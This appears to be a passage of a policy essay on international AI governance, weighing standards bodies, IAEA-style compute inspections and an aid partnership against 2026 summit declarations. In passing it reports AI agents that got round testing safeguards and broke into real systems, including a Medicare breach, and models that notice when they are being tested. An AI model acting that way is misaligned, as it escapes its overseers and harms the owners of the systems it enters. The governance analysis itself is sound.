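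Trager and colleagues suggest several partial solutions. Regulators could estimate efficiency from a model's computing use and test results, without seeing the method. A state could recommend a new threshold without explaining why, though other states would have less reason to accept it. The IAIO could also follow the IAEA in showing national intelligence only to a few staff who have signed confidentiality agreements. All of these depend on a government that wants the threshold to be right. Ho and colleagues suggest faster expert groups, which could also help. But the International AI Safety Report can stay fairly current partly because it is not binding, so its writers do not have to negotiate over it.

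An international body could not usefully regulate every chatbot. Ho and colleagues want it to concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, but expect difficulty deciding which systems qualify. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training is clear, and a regulator can check it before training begins. But it misses some dangers, because developers can greatly change what a large model does by building on top of it, and far more people can run a powerful model than can train one.

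The licensing sketch would probably have covered the unreleased model behind the Medicare breach, since it applies to development as well as release. But it has no specific provision for agents that have internet access during tests, because it was written in 2023 mainly to address what a model could tell a user. Standard-setters would have had to add one before June 2026, at a time when few governments were asking for it.

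Some of the difficulty goes away if the body sets standards for regulators and leaves the details to them. For instance, it could require every state to have someone who can order an unsafe test to stop, and that requirement would not need rewriting for each new model. This is probably the best argument for jurisdictional certification. However, national rules would differ more, so companies would get less of the harmonisation they want.

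### The network of AI safety institutes

No state has created an IAIO, but governments have begun to work on shared tests. After the Bletchley summit, several set up public institutes to evaluate advanced models. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding countries, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

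The members have run joint tests, in which institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. They began with Meta's Llama 3.1, and later rounds covered AI agents and safety in different languages. The main purpose was to learn why two teams can get different results from one model. Any certification scheme would need this work. A certificate would mean little if an institute in Tokyo passed a model and one in London failed it because the two phrased their questions differently.

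In late 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "Safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from theirs. It accurately describes the work of the network, which measures models but has no authority to approve them, audit governments or punish anyone.

At the G7 summit in June 2026, Altman called for an international forum that would, among other tasks, establish "globally accepted standards for testing". He also said that companies should not decide AI's future alone. His proposal resembles the first objective of the Governance Organization more than it resembles the inspectorate he suggested in 2023.

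### The Paris Call for AI Security

Macron followed up the G7 talks with a meeting on 9 November 2026, held partly by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary and executives of seven companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Security.

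Governments, developers and researchers promised to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, using the work of the institutes' network. The evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and to consider a special mechanism for international co-operation.

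Developers also promised to publish the known risks of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have ways to shut them down. Governments would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Much of this directly addresses the summer's incidents, including OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach.

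The declaration is weaker on enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's statement gives no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to supervising models. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies at the meeting. Nobody has yet precisely defined the commitments a company makes by signing, so it would be difficult to prove that it had broken them.

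Two weeks later, Macron said in a video message to the summit in Barbados that agreeing to the Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call.

Macron's idea resembles the import rule in the IAIO proposal, but it leaves out the assessment that makes such a rule useful. The United States bans an airline after assessing how well its home country supervises aviation. Macron's condition, as reported, requires only agreement to principles, which a careless developer can sign as easily as a careful one. It would also be easier to challenge under trade law, which favours restrictions based on recognised international standards. France could not impose it alone, because the European Union makes trade policy for its members. The EU's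 market is large enough for such a rule to matter, so the idea could become important if the common evaluation framework is created and the EU makes passing it the condition.

### The framework urged at Bridgetown

At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres and Mottley called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with a wider intended membership. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries in implementing these measures. The proposal is nearly the same as the Governance Organization's first objective, but under the UN's name.

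Accounts of the deadline differ. dpa-AFX quotes Guterres telling reporters that he asked member states to "begin discussions". Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, which relies on the news agency AFP, reports that he asked them to develop the framework within the next year. The difference is important because states could meet the first request even if their discussions lasted a decade. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue either request.

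The framework would be loose. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said before the summit that it is neither a treaty nor a regulation and that it would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Guterres told the summit that he did not assume one model would fit every country, and asked for comparable assessments and common terms, WAM (2026) reported. The plan would not give anyone the power to audit a state or bar it from a market.

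The loose design suits the participating countries. Gill noted that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country with no such team would gain much more from trainers and tests in its own languages than from a strict standard. The FATF and ICAO can reasonably penalise governments that fail to comply when they could, but an AI body that started with penalties would mostly punish governments that were unable to comply. Those governments would need help first, and the declaration contains no firm financial commitments, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

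Mottley's idea was more direct. She said that a purchase should be conditional on the buyer being able to switch off what it has bought. She also agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Barbados is too small to insist on either term by itself. But governments buy a lot of software, and if many small states put the same clause in their contracts, they would create an international standard without founding an organisation. Companies might well accept an off switch, since a customer can already stop paying, but they would resist liability much more strongly.

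Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the two most important governments, the United States and China, made pledges at Bridgetown. It reports that Gill and a co-author, Renata Dwan, had written that neither country supported earlier major safety initiatives. Before the summit, 32 states and the European Commission had backed a separate appeal by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models. Libnanews reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI at the centre of his country's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is slow and its members often quarrel, but both the United States and China belong to it.

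## An agency that monitors compliance, on the model of the IAEA

Neither the Paris Call nor the framework Guterres requested in Barbados gives anyone the power to check whether companies and governments keep their promises. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Ho and colleagues make checking compliance the second objective of their Advanced AI Governance Organization. They think states may need international monitoring when each has a reason to undercut the rules that the others follow. Suppose two countries promise to make developers test every new model for a month before releasing it. Each country's companies would gain a month by skipping the tests, and each government may suspect the other of allowing this. If neither can check, the promise may not last long.

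### From self-reports to inspections

The mildest form of monitoring is for states to report on themselves. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, governments publish their own emissions and their progress towards targets they chose. They could register large training runs in the same way under an agreement on AI. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University has proposed a similar system within countries, in which developers would confidentially notify a regulator about models with serious hacking abilities but would not need a licence. Self-reporting is inexpensive and helps honest governments learn from each other, but it offers no protection against a government that lies.

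Auditors like those of ICAO, the IMO and the FATF are more intrusive, and would soon notice a regulator with very few staff and no list of data centres. They would be much less likely to catch a competent government that secretly helped its companies cheat, since it could show them good laws and well-trained officials.

To catch a government that breaks the rules, inspectors would have to find and visit large data centres themselves, which Ho and colleagues compare in part to the IAEA's work. They warn that more intrusive monitoring is harder for states to agree on. Agreement is therefore least likely between rivals who distrust each other, although they need inspections most.

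### How IAEA safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that countries are not using nuclear material for weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) must accept these checks on all its nuclear material. A country starts by declaring what material it has and sending the IAEA the designs of its nuclear plants.

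The IAEA then keeps accounts of nuclear material. It divides a plant into areas, and the operator records everything that enters or leaves each one. If an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. About once a year the operator measures the whole stock and inspectors check the result. If the total is 548 kilograms, the operator has to explain the two-kilogram difference, which may be uranium stuck in the pipes or just measurement error.

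The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready for use in a bomb, and within a year if the country would first have to enrich it.

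Inspectors visit to check the records against the material. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory tests. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved anything. Accounting alone becomes unreliable in very large plants. If a plant extracts eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could go missing unnoticed.

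All this covers only what a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries may choose to join. Those that join also report on uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places, usually with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force.

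If inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the IAEA's director general takes it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find that a country has broken its agreement and report this to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA itself can do little more than withdraw its help.

### After a country is reported

North Korea is the clearest case in which inspectors found signs of a violation but the country still built a bomb. In 1992 their samples suggested that North Korea had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let them into two sites that might have settled the question, and in April 1993 the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council. The Council only urged it to comply, and a later deal with the United States broke down. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

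Iran's case went better for a time. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, four years after an exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant, and the Council imposed sanctions. The sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment and unusually thorough inspections. The United States left the agreement in 2018.

In both cases, inspectors produced evidence and the great powers decided how to respond. Enforcement would be harder for an AI agency that reported to the Security Council, because the United States and China can veto sanctions against themselves.

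The IAEA has also never had to police the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers admit its inspectors only to the civilian plants they choose, and the inspectors mainly check countries that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build bombs. An AI agency would have to start with the countries furthest ahead in AI, which seems a bigger flaw in the comparison than the difference between software and uranium. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites without a new world agency.

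### One treaty with inspectors and one without

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has its own inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare their weapons and certain chemical plants, and inspectors visit the plants and watch members destroy the weapons. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons have been harder to deal with. Investigators concluded that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine after the country joined in 2013. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has.

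The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the convention, secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. From 1995 governments negotiated a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the system would not catch violators and would put at risk the secrets of its defence laboratories and biotechnology companies.

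People now make the same two objections to inspecting AI developers. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention found a partial answer to the objection about secrets, though the talks still took more than a decade. A plant's managers may cover sensitive equipment or switch off computers during a visit, as long as they satisfy the inspectors some other way.

AI has something in common with both chemical and biological weapons. A data centre, like a chemical plant, is large and hard to move. A trained model is more like a germ, because a thief who steals one copy can make any number of others. Inspectors would therefore have a much better chance of controlling how developers train a dangerous model than of recovering it after it had spread.

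### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

Most proposals for AI inspections focus on compute. Advanced models need a lot of it, and the specialised chips that supply it come from a few companies in a few countries. Ho and colleagues think this may make major AI projects easier to track.

States might agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations until independent experts have approved the safety plan. A chip that performs 5×10¹⁴ useful operations per second would perform about 4.3×10²¹ in 100 days, so a developer would need about 23,000 chips to finish a run of that size in that time. With their cooling, chips of the kind sold in 2023 would draw roughly 32 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes. Inspectors would be very unlikely to miss a site that large if they knew which country to search.

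Monitoring would be harder a few years later. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has been 8 kilograms for decades, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in computing cost every two years, which comes partly from better chips and partly from better training methods. If the number of chips fell at the same rate, which is a simplification, an equally capable model would need about 2,300 chips after two years and 230 after four, few enough to fit in a single room.

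The research group Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of the gains from training methods alone in 2024. It found that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between five and 14 months. Applied to the example, and assuming that chips do not improve, its figures give these results:

| Rate of improvement | Chips needed after four years |
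|---|---|
| Tenfold every two years | 230 |
| Halving every 14 months | 2,150 |
| Halving every 8 months | 360 |
| Halving every 5 months | 30 |

The middle estimate is close to the one Ho and colleagues used, but the range is wide. Epoch AI measured how well models predict text, which may not show how well they design a toxin or break into a server. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that the gains depend heavily on scale and have been much smaller for small models. If so, the number of chips needed may fall more slowly as training runs shrink. Developers can also use less computing by training a new model on a stronger model's answers, a saving the estimates largely leave out.

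The agency could lower its threshold every year, but it would soon be inspecting universities and ordinary companies. Or it could leave the threshold alone and accept that inspections only provide a delay. Leading developers keep using more computing power, so the most capable models would still come from the largest sites, where inspectors would see them first. In the example, other groups would need two to four years to do the same thing with a few hundred or a few thousand chips. Governments could use those years to strengthen their computer systems or stockpile vaccines. That benefit is worthwhile, but much smaller than what people usually have in mind when they mention the IAEA.

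Inspections would also have to be more frequent than they are for some nuclear material. A developer with five times as many chips, about 116,000, could finish the same run in 20 days, so an agency that visited once a year could arrive long after the model was finished.

### What inspectors could check today

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes three tasks for inspectors, who would have to locate the chips, check that a known group of chips is not doing a large training run, and confirm that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. The report uses a limit on training operations as its example. According to the report, an ideal agreement might require approval of a developer's whole case for a model's safety, but AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that.

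Locating chips is the easiest task because it mostly uses old methods. Manufacturers have sales records, electricity companies know who uses 30 megawatts, and satellites can photograph large buildings and their cooling equipment. Inspectors can count the chips inside. But these methods don't show what the chips are doing, since a data centre that answers customers' questions looks much like one that trains a new model.

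For the second task, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, sketched a method in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep records of the training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, rerun parts of the work and check whether the fingerprints matched. They would need to sample very few chips to catch a large run. If a country had a million chips and a forbidden run used 23,000 of them, a sample of 200 would have a 99% chance of including at least one chip from that run. If the run used only 230 chips, the chance would fall below 5%, and inspectors would have to sample about 20,000 chips to restore it to 99%.

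Accounting for computing has the same weakness as accounting for plutonium. In a full year, the 23,000 chips in the example could perform about 3.7×10²⁶ operations. If the inspectors' totals were off by 1%, the developer could hide 3.7×10²⁴ operations, more than the licensing threshold of 10²⁴ that Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks that could cover for each other's failures. One is security features inside the chips, two are monitoring devices attached from outside, and the rest depend on people, such as whistleblowers. The report sets out options for dealing with several awkward problems:

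- A country that makes the chips might build in a hidden way to defeat the monitoring, so inspectors need a method of finding such flaws in very large numbers of chips.
- Chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation, which makes it hard to tell an honest rerun from a dishonest one.
- Developers sometimes repeat operations, so the total says less about how much training they have done.
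- Whistleblowers need protection from their own governments.

Researchers had proposed many such methods by 2025, but the report found it largely unclear how to combine them without creating new weaknesses. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and those that do have had little testing against a government determined to defeat them. An agency founded now could count chips and visit sites, but it could not assure its members that nobody was secretly training a dangerous model at a declared site.

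By late 2026, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, leading developers had begun giving independent evaluators the same access to their models that staff have. This could help with the third task, since the evaluators can see whether the model under test is the one the company uses. But a company that admits experts it trusts may still refuse inspectors from a rival country.

### Secrets and hidden projects

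Ho and colleagues expect some states to stay out of a strict agreement for fear that others will cheat in secret. Other states may refuse to join because inspectors could expose their secrets, and security rules for inspectors would only partly ease that fear. The automated monitoring Ho and colleagues suggest might help more, but each government would have to trust the devices, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to install one the other built. They would probably have to design the devices together and let each side take samples apart.

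Secret projects are the harder problem. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough to do six runs like the one in the example at once. An agency that began by asking states what they had would therefore start with incomplete accounts, as the IAEA did in Iraq. A state could also split a run between several smaller sites, though communication over long distances would slow it down.

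Ho and colleagues think this kind of monitoring would probably depend on negotiated arrangements instead of "national technical means", the satellites and other equipment that states use to watch each other without permission. They are right about monitoring what happens inside a data centre. But satellites and spies may be better than any international agency at finding the data centre, and the IAEA already uses information from its members' intelligence services.

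Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because nobody can control how the technology spreads, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Regroup Playbook prefers ICAO as a model, arguing that governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, while AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. These are good objections to an agency that tries to control AI in general, but they are less persuasive against one that monitors only the largest data centres, of which there are few, and leaves ordinary products to national regulators.

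However, the narrow agency would miss much of what went wrong in 2026, including the Medicare breach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also points out that countries may not need an agreement if the United States can keep its lead through chip export controls and very strong security around its models. That argument leaves out accidents in American laboratories, and the summer's incidents weakened it.

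Even so, a government that wants to be careful could use inspections to prove that it is holding back, which would make it easier for its rival to do the same. Without inspections, each side has to plan for the worst. Inspections can help in this way without catching every violation, as long as they would probably detect one large enough to change the balance between the two sides.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

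On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to AI systems that have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model. Independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
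- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The third request is the closest that a large group of governments has come to the Governance Organization. It includes both objectives that Ho and colleagues set out three years earlier, but in cautious terms. States would only "explore" the institution, which would "enable" verification and might never send inspectors. Some press coverage went further than the text. For example, Sonntagsblatt's *Warum wir eine globale Kontrollinstanz für Künstliche Intelligenz brauchen* (2026) reported that the leaders wanted a worldwide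 control authority. The Call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

Those thresholds would be harder to check than a limit on computing. Inspectors can estimate operations from chips and time, but they can find out what a model can do only by testing it, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Calling a meeting of states is also a mild response, though it might still be useful if it happened within days and the developer had to attend.

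The first request, for mandatory testing before deployment, would not have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face or Medicare because, as Biometric Update points out, they happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. Rules for how companies run their tests would have been more relevant. The request for shared incident reports fits the events better, since OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia.

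Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 states and the European Commission, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The number of states had risen to 21 by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026) reported that leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting on 28 October. Experts from the interested countries were due to discuss possible international mechanisms afterwards, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. By the Barbados summit in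 late November, 32 states and the Commission supported the Call.

The Call came together quickly. Støre told *The Wall Street Journal* that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, replied to his message within ten minutes to say Canada would join, according to *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek retelling by Reporter.gr. Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits. Guterres welcomed the Call the day it appeared, and the UN's scientific panel released a brief on the loss of human control at the same time, WAM reported.

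The obvious weakness is that the United States and China have not signed. Britain and France were also missing at the launch. According to Reporter.gr, the countries pushing hardest for safeguards are mostly users of AI and don't have the leading companies. Many analysts think a standards body would achieve little without American and Chinese support.

The signatories have more leverage than this suggests. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the United Arab Emirates is building some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States. Australia has bargaining power over planned data centres. These states could register every large site on their own territory, admit each other's inspectors and find out which methods work. They could not check training runs in American or Chinese laboratories, but they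 would have a tested system ready if either country later decided to take part.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the whole effort is a distraction. Its head, Matthias Spielkamp, said that governments were losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that a global agreement would take years, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. That would be faster, but it would leave a country like Australia dependent on European and American prosecutors, and it would do nothing about a government that runs a dangerous project itself. Governments could enforce existing laws while also negotiating a global agreement.

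### Washington's refusal

The American government has objected to global governance of AI at several meetings. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States, China and dozens of other countries signed a summit statement that called for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI but contained no binding commitments. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any form of global governance, The Brussels Times reported. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI. Kratsios then warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

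After meeting Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, later that month, Trump said he would rather not co-operate more closely "because we're leading by a lot". A lead does not have to produce this attitude, since the United States was much further ahead in 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy. But his view is coherent, because a leader gives up more secrets to inspectors than its rival does and gains little if it expects to stay in front. His position is weaker if the lead is short, or if the main danger is an accident in one of the leader's own laboratories.

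Several American developers have taken a different view. Altman told the UN that rival countries had co-operated before when a powerful new technology appeared. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggested an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a system of evaluations to track progress worldwide, according to Reporter.gr. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, Regroup Playbook reported. Those tools would have to include ways to check that others were slowing down too.

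### The hotline and China's position

At the meeting between Trump and Xi, the two governments agreed on a hotline to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents, The Irish Times reported. They also agreed to hold further talks, which American officials called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios and The Express Tribune. The next exchange is due by November.

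A hotline is at the mildest end of the scale that Ho and colleagues describe, because each side decides what to report, but it could still be a first step. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That same year they signed a treaty against most nuclear tests, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. They did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. AI developers are unlikely to wait 24 years, but states could follow the same order, starting with what they can check from outside each other's territory, which for AI would mean large data centres.

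China did not sign the Call, but it has been more supportive of the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should align their standards and form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also criticised Pax Silica, an American programme to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China, and said every country should be free to choose its own AI products.

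Fu's speech is somewhat encouraging, but a framework that works by consensus would let China block any rule it disliked, and China gives up nothing by supporting global governance in a speech while Washington is certain to refuse. His reported remarks do not address whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which would be the real test of its support. China also has reason to be wary of an agency that tracks chips, because the United States already restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a world register could look like a way to enforce American export controls. An agency would probably have to promise that its records would never be used for that purpose, and might have to offer China easier access to chips in return for inspections.

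At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked for a framework "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He did not say who would provide the oversight. The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build support before the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Biometric Update describes an emerging system in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce them and independent evaluators check compliance. Governments had not yet settled who would have enforcement power.

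## A partnership that spreads access to advanced AI

The Frontier AI Collaborative, the third institution in the 2023 paper, could give countries the use of AI systems that they could not build or afford alone. Ho and colleagues picture a partnership in which governments and aid programmes pool their money to buy technology from the leading companies or pay them to develop it. It might aim to help societies that the market serves badly. It might also give a broad group of countries legitimate access to powerful systems, partly for defence against harmful AI and partly as a reward for accepting rules, such as letting inspectors into their data centres.

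### What the market leaves out

Ho and colleagues give three reasons why companies may neglect people who could gain a lot from AI. The companies' systems may not work well in some languages or places, or may reflect the wrong values. Their prices may be too high. They may also limit how outsiders can use a model to protect trade secrets, which could, for example, stop a university from adapting it to diagnose local crop diseases.

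The moral case for sharing useful technology is older than AI. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Doctors elsewhere had nothing as good for difficult births until a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free. The seat belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

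Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technology this important. One of their five arguments is that people have a right to technology when it is necessary for health, food or schooling, or is the best feasible way to provide them. They accept that AI is not yet necessary for this in most cases, and that the claim weakens once people's basic needs are met. Because aid budgets are limited, on the human rights argument alone a Collaborative should pay for AI only where it does more good than a clinic or a road that costs the same.

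### Buying for poorer countries

Gavi, the first precedent, began in 2000. It orders vaccines for dozens of countries at once, so manufacturers can plan large production runs and charge less per dose. Each country pays a larger share of the cost as its income rises, until it pays the full cost itself.

Gavi also uses advance market commitments, in which donors promise to subsidise a product before companies have built the capacity to supply it. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. A manufacturer that joined had to supply an agreed number of doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, the fund paid it an extra $3.50 for each of its early doses.

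GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million that Gavi expected to need, so each could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. This covered the extra payment on about 64 million doses, roughly the first fifth of the 300 million that each would supply over the decade. By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children. The economist Michael Kremer, who had promoted such commitments, estimated with two colleagues that the vaccines had saved about 700,000 lives. But the first vaccines were already close to market when the donors made their promise, so it is hard to tell how many of these children would have received one anyway.

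A Collaborative could copy this method. Donors might promise $10 a year for each of the first million patients whose clinics use a reliable medical assistant in Tigrinya, a language in which machine translation has confused antibiotics with insecticides. In return, the supplier would have to charge no more than $1 a patient for the next ten years. A company that now expects almost no income from Tigrinya would then have a reason to build one.

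The product would be hard to describe because AI companies often replace a model within months, whereas a regulator can approve a vaccine and expect every later batch to match it. The Collaborative would have to test each new version, and its contract would have to prohibit the supplier from withdrawing the old one without a substitute.

The Global Fund, which started work in 2002, mainly gives grants. Officials, doctors, charities and patients in each country apply together, independent experts review the plan, and the Fund can cut the grant if a programme misses its targets. It also buys in bulk. In 2023 it negotiated a price of less than $45 a year for a standard HIV treatment, which had cost more than $10,000 a year around 2000. Most of that fall came from competition from generic drug makers. The Fund estimates that the programmes it supports have saved 70 million lives.

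The board of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has 20 votes, ten for donors and ten for recipient countries, charities and people living with the diseases. An AI partnership could usefully copy this rule, because companies and rich governments would otherwise have to guess what a clinic in Eritrea needs.

Gavi and the Global Fund, two models for the Collaborative, depend on donors who can withdraw their support. In 2025 the American government said it would stop funding Gavi, which then raised about $9 billion for the next five years against a target of $11.9 billion. The Global Fund raised about $11 billion of the $18 billion it wanted. A Collaborative would have to ask many of the same governments for money, which would probably leave less for Gavi or the Global Fund.

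### The bargain behind Atoms for Peace

The Collaborative's second aim is more political, and Ho and colleagues call this part speculative. They suggest offering the Collaborative's technology to countries that agree to regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military uses. They also hope that a neutral group of countries with good technology would make an AI race less dangerous, because falling behind would matter less.

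President Eisenhower made the best-known offer of this kind in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would share it out for medicine, farming and electricity. The IAEA opened in 1957 but never became the large uranium store he had described, because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply their partners directly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then offered peaceful nuclear technology to all countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards.

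The results were mixed. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, after India promised to use them peacefully. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. The approach has worked better with the United Arab Emirates, which promised the United States in 2009 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. It now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors built by a South Korean company. The Emirates still depend on foreign fuel and parts, whereas India already had what it needed and its reactor had no inspectors.

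An AI partnership should therefore offer a service that members need every month rather than a gift they can keep. Even then, the offer would appeal mainly to countries without their own advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes shared technology as an incentive for those states. It adds that leading countries might like the arrangement because it could win them a larger share of the world market. But they would gain that share by selling, without having to restrain themselves, so the United States and China would need another reason to accept limits.

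The IAEA's fuel bank is a smaller, later version of the store Eisenhower proposed. Its warehouse in Kazakhstan can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large power reactor for about three years. Donors gave $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity. A country that has run out of other suppliers can buy the uranium at the market price if it has a full safeguards agreement and a clean record with the inspectors. It does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

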